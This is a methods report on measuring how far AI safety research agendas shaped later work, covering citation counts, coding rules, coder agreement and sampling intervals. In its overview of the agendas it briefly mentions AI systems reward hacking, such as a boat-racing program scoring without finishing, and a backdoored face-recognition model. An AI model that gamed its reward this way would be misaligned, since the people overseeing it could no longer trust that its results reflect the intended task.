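# Measuring the influence of AI safety research agendas through citations, grants and curricula

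## What an AI safety research agenda is and what counts as influence

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers in the field have published many research agendas, which are documents that list open problems the authors want other people to work on. This report calls these "listed problems." Most agendas also review earlier work, but their purpose is to influence what readers do next. The authors usually have no money to hand out and no authority over anyone, so they can only persuade. Whether they succeeded is an empirical question, and some people have practical reasons to want an answer.

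*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems. Within the week, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it, in a post with the same title for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), as a guide to "what sorts of research we would be most excited to fund". A funder that recommends such a list takes a risk on it, and would like to know whether researchers changed their plans because of the list or simply cited it for plans they already had.

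Students use agendas to choose topics. Open Philanthropy offered applicants to its AI fellowship a set of example research topics from its technical advisers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation addressed to mathematicians, presents its open problems as entry points and advises newcomers to pick one whose language "already feels like home". A thesis takes years, and a student about to commit them has reason to ask what became of the problems on older lists. Authors want to know as well, because one agenda often builds on another: Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, revised and expanded the 2016 list "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". (ML is machine learning, the family of methods in which a system learns from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules.)

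### The agendas of 2016 and 2021

The six authors of the 2016 agenda worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a machine learning system. They set aside scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought led to imprecise speculation, and looked for problems on which people could run experiments straight away. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google announcement of the paper, described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all of them:

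- Avoiding negative side effects: a system should reach its goal without damaging things that the goal leaves out. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a system should not earn its reward, the score it learns to maximise, in a way that defeats the point of the reward. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
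- Scalable oversight: a system has to learn the right behaviour even though people can check only a little of its work closely. The robot should bin stray candy wrappers and put aside stray phones, but it cannot keep asking the staff what belongs to whom.
- Safe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error should not try things with disastrous results. Experimenting with mopping strategies is fine; putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet is not.
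- Robustness to distributional shift: a system should behave sensibly, and recognise its own ignorance, when conditions differ from those of its training. Harsh cleaning materials that worked on a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office.

Amodei and colleagues sorted these problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, the need for scalable oversight comes from an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often, and the other two come from the learning process itself. They also proposed starter experiments, such as testing whether an agent moving a block in a toy world avoids the vases around it without being told to. The paper's abstract uses "scalable supervision" instead of "scalable oversight", so a search for only one of the phrases may miss relevant text.

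The 2021 agenda has four authors, two of whom (John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt) had also co-written the 2016 one. Hendrycks and colleagues began by complaining that researchers accept the importance of safety but often cannot tell what to prioritise. They proposed four areas, divided into twelve narrower problems.

Robustness means building systems that keep working through rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a tilted or half-hidden stop sign and ignore one printed on a shirt. Monitoring means helping human operators spot misuse, malfunction and functions hidden inside a model. For example, a face-recognition lock with a backdoor might work normally except when an attacker wears a particular piece of jewellery, which makes it let the attacker in.

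Alignment means giving systems objectives that reflect human values, which are hard to write down, and getting the systems to pursue those objectives safely. For example, a program in a boat-racing game learned to score highly without finishing the race, while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce dangers in a model's surroundings, such as by finding and patching holes in the software around it before attackers exploit them.

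The boat race is an example of reward hacking, which appears in the 2021 agenda as "proxy gaming". Side effects also appear there, under "unintended consequences". A 2022 paper on side effects therefore addresses a problem on both lists, and counting cannot determine which list deserves credit for it.

People have kept writing agendas. Alur, Durrett and colleagues (2025) wrote *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* after a meeting of researchers, some of whom already held safety grants from the US National Science Foundation, so some of the funding came before the agenda. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the kinds of people who should work on each problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) has 18 priority areas and describes itself as a "living" draft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors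 from 13 countries, updates a 2025 edition and makes societal resilience a separate fourth area. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which was published only in September. As of December 2026, the oldest of these agendas is about eighteen months old. Few projects begun in response to them could have finished, so a low count now would be almost no guide to their eventual influence.

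### Four levels of claim

Someone who says that the 2016 agenda worked could be making any of four claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. All the cases below are invented.

The weakest claim of influence is notice, which means only that people knew of the agenda. For example, a doctoral student writing a paper about warehouse robots might cite the 2016 agenda in her first paragraph, where she remarks that concern about AI safety is growing. She could delete that sentence without changing anything else in the paper.

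The next case is adoption of wording, or relabelling, which means describing work already under way in an agenda's vocabulary without changing the work. For example, a laboratory might spend six years on helicopters that learn to fly without crashing, calling this risk-sensitive control, and then start calling it safe exploration in its 2017 papers. The algorithm, experiments and staff are the same. Relabelling adds no research, though it may do some good because a common name helps people find one another's papers.

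A third claim is uptake, which means work on a listed problem after the agenda appeared, whatever caused it. For example, two engineers might publish a method that trains a household robot to leave objects where it found them because a customer complained about a broken lamp. Their paper would count as uptake of the side-effects problem even if neither engineer had read any AI safety agenda.

Influence is the part of the uptake that would not have happened, or would have happened later or differently, without the agenda. Suppose a robotics group has finished a grant proposal on faster grasping, but one member reads the 2016 agenda and persuades the others to shelve the proposal and spend the next three years on side effects. This work counts as influence because the group would otherwise have pursued grasping, and nobody else was about to study side effects.

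The gap between uptake and influence is easiest to see with a little arithmetic. Let $U(t)$ be the number of papers on a listed problem in the first $t$ years after the agenda, and let $U_0(t)$ be the number that would have appeared in the same years had nobody published it. This second history is the counterfactual. The extra papers due to the agenda are then

$$U(t) - U_0(t).$$

If researchers publish 40 papers in three years and would have published 30 without the agenda, uptake is 40 and influence is 10. Only the 40 can be observed. Even if both numbers were known, subtracting them could mislead. If the total by year six would have been 70 either way, the difference is zero, even though the field had some of those results years sooner. Subtraction also misses the influence of an agenda that changes the kind of papers people write but not the number, for example by leading them to do experiments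 instead of theory.

There is good reason to think $U_0$ is often large. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems and referred readers to two existing reviews of it. Hendrycks and colleagues rated how neglected each of their problems was, and put resistance to adversarial attack among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Papers on both subjects would have kept appearing without either list. Side effects and reward hacking had been studied less by 2016, so a later rise in papers on them is better evidence of influence. It is not decisive, because Amodei and colleagues pointed to three trends that made their problems more pressing: the promise of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. Those trends could have led researchers to the same problems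 without the list.

Personal ties make an agenda's influence even harder to measure. Karnofsky disclosed that four of the 2016 agenda's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. They could have influenced the funder in conversation even if they had never written a paper. Research in a quite different setting suggests taking this possibility seriously. *Knowledge in process* (de Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010) examined how Dutch municipalities use epidemiological research, and settled on a model in which use grows out of contact between researchers and policymakers rather than a one-way path from report to decision. If AI safety funding works at all like that, a measure of the authors' influence will overstate the influence of their document.

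Scholars of research use have similar scales. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, analysed survey answers from 1,129 Canadian social scientists about six stages (transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application). Each stage builds on the one before, whereas the four levels for agendas are not cumulative. The two engineers took up a problem without noticing any agenda, and the helicopter laboratory adopted the words without starting new work. A high citation count should therefore not be treated as partial progress towards influence.

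Landry and colleagues report an older distinction, between instrumental and symbolic use of research, that applies better here. Use is instrumental when a study leads people to decisions they would not have made otherwise, which is the counterfactual test, and symbolic when people invoke research to legitimate views they already hold. A funder that borrows an agenda's phrases for a programme it had planned anyway is using the agenda symbolically.

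### What each indicator can support

Nobody observes influence directly, so evaluators use indicators, which are countable things that stand in for uptake or influence. The table shows the highest level of claim that each indicator can support on its own, under favourable conditions.

| Indicator | Highest level | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers that cite the agenda | Notice | A passing mention counts as much as a real debt |
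| Citations sorted by citation function, the job each one does in its paper | Uptake | Authors may credit an agenda for a project they had already begun |
| Number of papers on a topic | Uptake | A topic can grow for other reasons |
| Wording of grant calls, in which funders invite applications on stated topics | Adoption of wording | The funder may have wanted the same work before, and a call is not yet research |
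| Funded researchers' work before and after the grant | Uptake | The money, not the list, may explain a change of direction |
| Course syllabi | Adoption of wording | Students who read about a problem may never work on it |
| Workshops | Uptake | Organisers may gather work already under way |
| Competitions and testbeds (shared environments, datasets or benchmarks for trying out methods) | Uptake | Entrants may come for the prize, and users for a convenient benchmark |
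| Comparison with an estimated counterfactual | Influence | The estimate rests on assumptions that nobody can fully check |

Only the last row reaches influence, which has to be inferred because it depends on what would have happened if the agenda had never appeared. The rows that stop at uptake are also difficult, because an evaluator who wants to count work on a listed problem must first decide which work belongs to it. The 2021 agenda, for example, uses "alignment" to cover everything from modelling human wellbeing to stopping a program from cheating at a boat race.

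## Turning an agenda into a list of problems that can be counted

Amodei and colleagues spent several pages on each of their five problems, but gave no test for deciding whether somebody else's paper is about one of them. An evaluator has to write that test. The usual tool is a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting ("coding") papers into categories. Preparing one takes six steps:

1. Split the agenda into separate problems.
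2. Write an inclusion rule for each problem, stating which papers count.
3. List the other names people use for the problem, including later ones.
4. Record work on the problem from before the agenda.
5. Fix the time window.
6. Have two people code a trial sample independently, and revise the rules where they disagree.

### Splitting the agenda and writing the rules

A workable unit for counting is a problem that a single paper could address. The 2016 agenda needs little splitting to get there, but the four areas of the 2021 agenda need much more. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues put both the search for backdoors and calibration, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, under "Monitoring". People who work on one may know nothing about the other, and a single count for monitoring would rise if either field grew.

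Some papers will still fit two problems. Having a person approve a robot's risky moves is a method of safe exploration, but Amodei and colleagues point out that it runs into the scalable oversight problem when there are too many moves to check. The evaluator can allow two labels, which makes the counts add up to more than the number of papers, or require one. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) assigned each of 4,790 software engineering papers to exactly one of 22 categories, based on its main problem rather than its technique.

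An inclusion rule must specify how central the problem has to be to a paper. Saghi and colleagues counted a paper as AI research only if AI was a central method or object of study. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers, and rated safety as a side note, a co-equal goal or the primary goal. Excluding papers in which safety was a side note removed 990 of the 3,172 that had passed a first screening as safety research.

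The rule also has to specify what coders may read. Silva and Oduro used only titles and abstracts, which saves time but misses anything that appears only in the body of the paper. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, let coders use the full text and linked materials when scoring alignment papers for rigour, and told them to give the lower score when in doubt. Evaluators should decide doubtful cases against the result they expect. For example, someone who hopes to show that an agenda mattered should leave doubtful papers out.

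The table below applies the first four steps to the 2016 problems. The rules are suggestions. The names come from the two agendas and from a keyword list that Roytburg and Miller (2025) compiled to find safety papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The earlier work is what Amodei and colleagues reviewed.

| Problem | A paper counts if its main aim is to... | Other names and related search terms | Work before the agenda |
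|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | stop a system from damaging things its objective leaves out | low impact, impact regularizer, unintended consequences | Little, mostly informal |
| Reward hacking | explain, detect or prevent high reward earned against the designer's intent | specification gaming, proxy gaming, wireheading, Goodhart's law | Theory of wireheading; feedback loops in advertising |
| Scalable oversight | train or check a system when careful evaluation costs too much to do often | scalable supervision, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, process supervision, human feedback | Learning from few or rough labels |
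| Safe exploration | let a system learn by trial and error without disastrous actions | risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, bounded exploration | A large literature with its own reviews |
| Distributional shift | keep a system reliable, or aware of its limits, on data unlike its training data | distributional change, covariate shift, concept drift, out-of-distribution | Several long-established fields |

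The names in a row are not exact equivalents. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking, but wireheading, in which a system tampers with the source of its reward, is only one kind of it. "Human feedback" is much broader than scalable oversight, so an evaluator who counts every paper on training with human ratings will get a far higher total than one who does not. The codebook should record these differences. It also has to track changes in terminology, because a search for the 2016 phrase alone could show interest in a problem falling when researchers had only started using a different term.

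Searching for a long list of names also returns unrelated papers. Silva and Oduro note, for example, that "alignment" can mean lining up two images. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers. The keywords caught 90.67% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41.3%. The 90.67% is inflated, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. Keywords are therefore useful for collecting candidates, but each candidate must then be checked against the inclusion rule. Roytburg and Miller used a language model for this step, which cut 11,831 candidates on safety or ethics to 6,442.

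### Three papers under two rules

Amodei and colleagues cite three papers on reward hacking that make a good test of an inclusion rule. Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose a way to avoid wireheading. Bird and Layzell (2002) describe an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby computer. Bottou and colleagues (2013) write about advertising systems, which can display a briefly popular advert more prominently and so make it more popular still.

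Under the strict rule in the table, only Everitt and Hutter's paper counts. Bird and Layzell were interested in how new sensors evolve, and Bottou and colleagues in counterfactual reasoning, which estimates what would have happened if a system had acted differently. A looser rule could admit any paper describing a system that meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. That rule would raise the count from one to three, provided the coder accepts, as Amodei and colleagues did, that a runaway feedback loop is a form of reward hacking.

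Either rule is defensible, but the evaluator must apply the same one to work from before and after the agenda was published. Counting earlier work loosely and later work strictly would understate growth, and doing the reverse would overstate it.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and found that only 27.3% were safety papers under a narrower definition, which centres on highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control. Another 31.0% were classed as reliability and explanation, and most of the rest as general machine learning. This definition suits a study of what AI companies now treat as safety, but it would work poorly for tracking what became of the 2016 agenda. A paper on how an ordinary image classifier copes with unfamiliar data, for example, is about distributional shift but would fall outside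 the safety class.

### Earlier work and the time window

Distributional shift also shows why the codebook needs a record of earlier work. Amodei and colleagues cite a 1988 survey on detecting changes in signals, and remark that a full review of the relevant fields would need its own paper. An evaluator who starts counting in 2016 will find many papers on the subject, but most of them may continue research older than the agenda.

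Evaluators could borrow a method from Saghi and colleagues, who mapped the problems that software engineering papers addressed in 2018–2022. They then compared 1,318 later AI papers with the map and labeled each paper's problem as established, reframed or new. They found that 92.6% of the papers took up established problems and only 90 posed new ones, though no second person checked these labels. To evaluate an agenda, evaluators would map the problems addressed in the years before its publication.

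The window needs a more exact start than a calendar year. Everitt and Hutter's paper came out in May 2016, a month before the agenda that cites it, so a count of everything from 2016 onwards would include it as uptake. Papers from the first few months after the agenda are also weak evidence of uptake, since most report projects that were already under way. It makes sense to leave a gap of perhaps a year and to check whether the result depends on its length. The window should end at the last date for which the records are complete. Saghi and colleagues left 2026 out of comparisons that needed full years, because one of their three conferences had not yet published its proceedings.

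### Agreement between coders

The trial sample is needed because a rule that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of 153 papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, used four trial rounds of ten papers each. The team met after every round to merge, refine or add categories, and coded the remaining papers only after the fourth round.

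Suppose that Asha and Tom each read the same 100 papers and decide whether each one is about side effects. The numbers are invented:

| | Tom: yes | Tom: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha: yes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Asha: no | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90 papers, which sounds excellent. But both of them answer "no" nearly all the time, so they would agree often even if they never opened the papers. Asha says yes to 10% and Tom to 12%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes to $0.10 \times 0.12 = 0.012$ of the papers and both say no to $0.90 \times 0.88 = 0.792$, which makes 0.804 in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get beyond this chance level, as a fraction of the distance to perfect agreement. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for agreement expected by chance,

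$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} \approx 0.49.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Asha and Tom's agreement is only moderate because, as the table shows, at least one of them said yes to 16 papers but both said yes to just six. If each had said yes to half the papers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

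Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in practice. Two coders working for Saghi and colleagues agreed on 65.9% of papers when choosing among 22 problems, and on 86.4% when choosing among three attitudes to AI. The kappas were much closer, at 0.624 and 0.680. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 9% for the problems and 57% for the attitudes.

One weakness of kappa is that it drops sharply when one answer dominates. Silva and Oduro compared two language models' judgments of whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper. The models agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.79. Ideally, evaluators would publish the whole table of agreements and disagreements so that readers don't have to rely on one coefficient.

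Publishing the table also lets readers find mistakes. Roytburg and Miller report that two annotators checked 120 of the language model's decisions, agreed on 111, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the reported figure appears to be the raw agreement rate. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so its true value must be lower.

Rare topics need a balanced sample instead of a random one. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied a type of claim found in 5.7% of the records from an online community. A random hundred would have contained about six examples, too few to test the rule, so the check used 50 records that the first coder had marked as positive and 50 marked as negative. Side effects may well be as rare among machine learning papers, and a balanced sample would work there too. However, the resulting kappa applies only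 to the balanced sample unless the evaluator reweights it to represent the whole collection, as Silva and Oduro did.

### Circular categories

Two coders can agree perfectly on categories that prejudge the answer. If an evaluator makes one category for each of the five problems of 2016 and tells the coders to put every safety paper in the nearest one, the evaluator will find that the whole field works on the agenda's problems, even if nobody has ever read the agenda. This fault, called circularity, also hides whatever the agenda left out. Silva and Oduro classed 761 of 2,182 safety papers as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Amodei and colleagues mentioned that subject only in a list of related topics, under "transparency", so using only the five categories would misclassify more than a third of Silva and Oduro's safety papers.

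Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys that consider the five problems in the 2016 agenda. This did little harm to their own study of whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. But using their collection to test whether safety research follows the 2016 agenda would be circular, because papers got into it partly by using the agenda's vocabulary. The bias would also favour some of the five problems over others. Roytburg and Miller print about 80 of their 114 keywords, and these include reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift but no term for side effects or safe exploration.

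Newer agendas can distort the picture the other way. Silva and Oduro adapted 19 safety categories from 2025 agendas, and only one of the five older problems, scalable oversight, has its own category. A reader could easily conclude that research on the other four had ended.

A safer approach is to build the categories from the papers and match them to the agenda afterwards. The reviewers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) read each paper in full, added their own keywords to its authors' keywords, merged these as they went, and grouped the papers by risk and method only at the end. Saghi and colleagues started from conference session names and authors' keywords, and kept an "Other" category for papers that fitted nowhere else. If "Other" is large, the list of problems is incomplete. Even this approach is not entirely neutral, because authors who have adopted an agenda's vocabulary will use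 it in their keywords.

### Fixing the rules in advance

All these steps involve choices, which leaves room for wishful thinking. If an evaluator can use a strict or a loose rule, search abstracts or full texts, and start the window in 2016 or 2017, each problem has eight possible counts. Someone who tries all eight and publishes the highest may sincerely believe that it came from the best method.

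The remedy is to write the rules down before seeing the results, preferably in a public registry that dates them. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) did this for *Frontier Lag*, their audit of academic papers that test language models. They registered their hypotheses and the procedure for choosing papers, which reduced 112,303 records to 18,574. The data supported two of their main hypotheses but not a third, and they reported all three outcomes. Authors who don't register a plan can drop an unsuccessful hypothesis without readers knowing.

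Registering a rule doesn't make it sensible, and evaluators can still change it afterwards. Navaie registered a plan to code at least 30 alignment papers and promised to log any departures from it. If an evaluator discovers halfway through that researchers have a new name for reward hacking, they should add the name, search the whole window again, and publish the counts with and without it.

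## Counting and sorting the papers that cite an agenda

The quickest way to look for signs of an agenda's influence is to count the papers that cite it. An undated blog post looking back on the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues gives a Google Scholar count of 3,661. The post refers to an article from August 2025, so the count is no older than that, and it has probably grown since. The blogger takes the count as a sign of significant impact on later research. It may be, but the count includes papers that mention the agenda only in passing, and it may count some papers twice. An evaluator who wants to know more has to get the list of citing papers, clean it, and read some of them.

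### Choosing an index

A citation index is a database that records which publications cite which. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Google Scholar searches the web for a wide range of academic papers and gives a citation count for each. Its breadth makes it a good source for an overall count, but it has no official bulk download, so it is poorly suited to sorting thousands of entries.

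Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, lets users download its records through a programming interface. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) used these records to test whether people who study reward models (which score a system's outputs during training) and people who study evaluation metrics cite each other. This produced roughly 10,000 citations per field per year.

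Semantic Scholar's coverage is narrower than Google Scholar's. According to its help page *How does Semantic Scholar calculate H-index?*, it holds mainly articles and preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review), with very few books and no patents. Some publishers also do not share their reference lists openly. A book's citation of the 2016 agenda could appear only in Google Scholar's total.

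A search by author can miss an agenda. On Rankless, a site built on the open database OpenAlex, *Dario Amodei* lists 14 papers by the 2016 agenda's first author. Most are about nerve cells or proteins, and the agenda is not among them. Rankless warns that its source has incomplete records and sometimes has trouble telling authors apart. OpenAlex may still hold the agenda under a different author record, so searching by title or by DOI, a document's permanent identifier, is safer.

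Totals also differ because sites count different things. Rankless' *Dan Hendrycks* lists about 15,200 total citations for the first author of the 2021 agenda but only 637 "indexed" ones, which come from other papers in the index that have themselves been cited.

Anyone comparing the 2016 and 2021 agendas should look both up in the same index on the same day, and publish the date. Roytburg and Miller reported that they downloaded their bibliographic data on 11 October 2025.

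### Cleaning the list

Amodei and colleagues posted two versions of their agenda, in June and July 2016. Hendrycks and colleagues posted five versions of theirs between September 2021 and June 2022. An index that treats versions as separate works splits an agenda's citations among several records, so the evaluator has to find all the records and pool the papers that cite any of them.

Citing papers can also have several versions. If a student posts a preprint, presents a short version at a workshop, and publishes the final version in a journal, an index may count the work as three citations. Matching DOIs will not always catch the duplicates, because each version can have its own DOI. The evaluator should also compare titles and authors, check near matches by hand, and keep the earliest date.

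The next step is to separate out citations by the agenda's own authors. Some of their later papers are real work on the listed problems. Christiano, Amodei and four other people wrote a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which the blog post names as one of the first to carry out the agenda's proposals. But Christiano and Amodei already believed in the agenda, so their paper is not evidence that the agenda persuaded anyone else.

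A program that looks for exact names would miss some self-citations, because a person's name can vary between sources. Christiano's own publication list has "Dandelion Mané" where the agenda by Amodei and colleagues has "Dan Mané", and the DBLP bibliography lists that agenda under "Paul F. Christiano" instead of "Paul Christiano".

Papers by the authors' colleagues are harder to classify. Some colleagues, like the authors' friends at Open Philanthropy, could have picked up the ideas in conversation, but Google is so large that many of its researchers have never met any of the authors. People also change employers. Amodei and Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, so a 2023 Anthropic paper came from their colleagues even though the company did not exist in 2016. The simplest solution is to publish three totals: all citing papers, those not by the authors, and those by neither the authors nor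 their colleagues.

### Allowing for field and year

A post on The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, asks whether 25 citations are few or many. The answer depends on how many other papers get. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports an average of 33 citations for AI safety articles and 16 for AI articles overall. A paper with 25 citations is therefore below average for AI safety but well above average for AI as a whole.

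The usual correction divides a paper's citations, $c$, by the average for papers from the same field $f$ and year $y$:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{c}{\bar{c}_{f,y}}.$$

With ETO's averages, the paper with 25 citations would score 0.76 as a safety paper and 1.56 as an AI paper. Publication year also matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations, so ETO identifies highly cited articles by taking the top 10% from each year. An agenda covers several topics and reports few results of its own, so other agendas and review articles make a fairer comparison than ordinary research papers.

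Citation counts also need correcting for growth in the citing field. Suppose 100 of 1,000 safety papers cite an agenda in one year, and 300 of 6,000 do so several years later. The number of citing papers has tripled, but their share of the field has halved, from 10% to 5%. Both figures are worth reporting, because the count shows that more people are mentioning the agenda and the share shows that it has become less central to the field.

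### Responses that the indexes miss

A lot of AI safety discussion takes place outside journals and conferences. Karnofsky's recommendation of the 2016 agenda was a blog post, which a citation index would not normally include. Nor would it normally include posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, or many of the reports that AI companies publish on their own websites. Academic papers do cite such sources. Roytburg and Miller's reference list includes an Alignment Forum post and one of Anthropic's data repositories, along with the 2016 agenda. But if the forum post cites the agenda, the index will probably not record that citation. These gaps particularly affect citations by the people most likely to have read the agenda.

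An evaluator can fill some of the gaps by searching these sites directly. This is feasible for a single year: *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covered all the Alignment Forum posts along with the year's alignment preprints, and organised about 800 links. The evaluator should report citations from posts separately, since a two-paragraph comment is hardly equivalent to a year-long experiment.

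Researchers also use ideas without citing where they came from. Physics World's *‘Hidden’ citations conceal the true impact of scientific research* (2024) describes a machine learning study which found that papers often go uncited once their concepts have become common knowledge. "Reward hacking" may have reached that stage. If it has, citations of the 2016 agenda could fall even as more people work on the problem.

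### Reading what a citation does

Coders determine what a citation is for by reading the sentence it appears in, the sentences before and after it, and the part of the introduction that describes the paper's aims. The table gives a workable set of citation functions. The last two examples are invented.

| Citation function | What the agenda supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background | History or general context | Navaie names the 2016 agenda among works that developed the idea of alignment as prevention |
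| Definition | The meaning of a term | Gehrmann cites it on introducing "reward hacking" |
| Support | Backing for a claim | Navaie cites it, with four other works, in favour of adversarial testing and similar checks |
| Use | A method or experiment | A paper runs the agenda's proposed test with a block and some vases |
| Research question | The problem the paper tries to solve | A paper designs a penalty for side effects and says that the agenda prompted the project |

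A paper can cite an agenda several times for different purposes. Coders should label every mention and then classify the paper by the most substantial one, the one whose label is lowest in the table. Gehrmann cites the 2016 agenda twice for reward hacking, so that paper goes under "definition". Navaie cites it at least five times, but always for background or support.

Papers that work on a listed problem but cite the agenda only in passing are hard to classify. Suppose a paper begins, "Reward hacking is a serious problem," cites the agenda, and continues, "We propose a way to prevent it." The topic matches, but nothing in the text shows that the authors got their question from the agenda. A strict coder would put this citation under "background" and leave the topic match for a separate count of papers on reward hacking. As with sorting by topic, two people should code a trial sample first.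 Even a clear credit to the agenda reflects only what the authors chose to write, which is one reason to ask them directly, as in the survey that the University of Michigan School of Information describes.

Most citations will probably be minor. In studies where people judged citations by hand, they considered between 10.3% and 17.9% influential, according to a review by Pride and Knoth quoted in Lemire (2017). Taking a research question from a paper is a narrower test than being influenced by it in some way, so the figure for an agenda could well be lower.

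### Automatic labels

Semantic Scholar tries to do this sorting automatically, and marks some citations as "highly influential". The method comes from Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni's *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (2015), which defined an important citation as one showing that the new work uses or extends the cited work, labelled a set of examples, and trained a classifier to recognise such citations. According to Semantic Scholar's help page *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, the factors in its model include how often a paper cites a work and the text around each citation. The model needs the full text, so a paper that Semantic Scholar cannot open may not get the label, even if it draws heavily on the agenda.

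Counting mentions is a reasonable shortcut, but it can mislead. A model that relies on it might classify Navaie's five or more citations of the 2016 agenda as heavy use, though the paper's question doesn't come from any of them. It might also miss the influence on a roboticist who changes projects after reading the agenda but cites it only once, in the introduction.

Dardas, Sallam and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Research Impact Based on Semantic Scholar Highly Influential Citations, Total Citations*, tested Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" citation labels on COVID-19 papers by researchers in Jordan. Semantic Scholar had given the label to 413 of 9,029 citations (4.57%). For the ten papers with the most labelled citations, they checked those citations by hand and judged the label correct for only 33 of 217 (15%), including none of the 38 for one paper.

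That is a poor result, within the range that Pride and Knoth reported for citations in general, so on these ten papers the label may have been little better than picking citations at random. The comparison is rough because the studies used different fields and different judges. Choosing the papers with the most labels also favours those with the most false labels, so the label may be more accurate on other papers. The hand check covered only labelled citations, so it could not show how many influential ones the model had missed.

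Semantic Scholar also sorts citations into background, method and result, but these categories covered at most 36% of the citations in the Jordanian sample. Background is the most likely label for nearly all citations of an agenda, because agendas have few methods or results to cite. That category includes citations that justify the importance of a topic, so it could group together a citation from a paper that exists because of the agenda and one from a paper that mentions it out of politeness.

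A current language model could instead apply the evaluator's own codebook to the full text of every citing paper. The evaluator would still need to code a random sample by hand to find out how often the model was wrong.

### Estimating a total from a sample

In an invented example, 2,149 citing papers remain after cleaning. The evaluator reads a random sample of 200 and finds that 8 take their research question from the agenda. That is 4%, which suggests about 86 papers in the whole collection. But another random sample of 200 might have included 5 or 12 such papers.

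The Wilson interval gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. If $\hat{p}$ is the proportion found, $n$ is the number of papers read, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 8 papers out of 200, this becomes

$$\frac{0.0496 \pm 0.0288}{1.0192},$$

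or about 2.0% to 7.7%. Multiplying by 2,149 gives roughly 44 to 165 papers. Reading 800 papers instead of 200 would make the interval about half as wide.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for coding mistakes, which matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. If the coders wrongly marked yes for only 2% of the papers that did not take their question from the agenda, they would add about four false cases, or half of the eight. Having a second person read every paper marked yes is worthwhile.

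A simpler formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives a range from 0% to 0% when the sample contains no cases, even though a small sample can't prove that none exist elsewhere. The Wilson interval avoids this. In a 2026 pilot, Navaie checked whether ten alignment papers cited any independent verification of their central claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. None did, and the 95% Wilson interval ran from 0% to 27.8%. With a single case, it would have run from 1.8% to 40.4%.

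Navaie concluded that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. This conclusion is a little strong, since the interval allows a rate above one paper in four. The calculation also assumes a random sample and correct coding, whereas this pilot took set numbers of papers from four areas and had only one coder. An evaluator who found no cases would have to read 73 papers to bring the upper limit below 5%.

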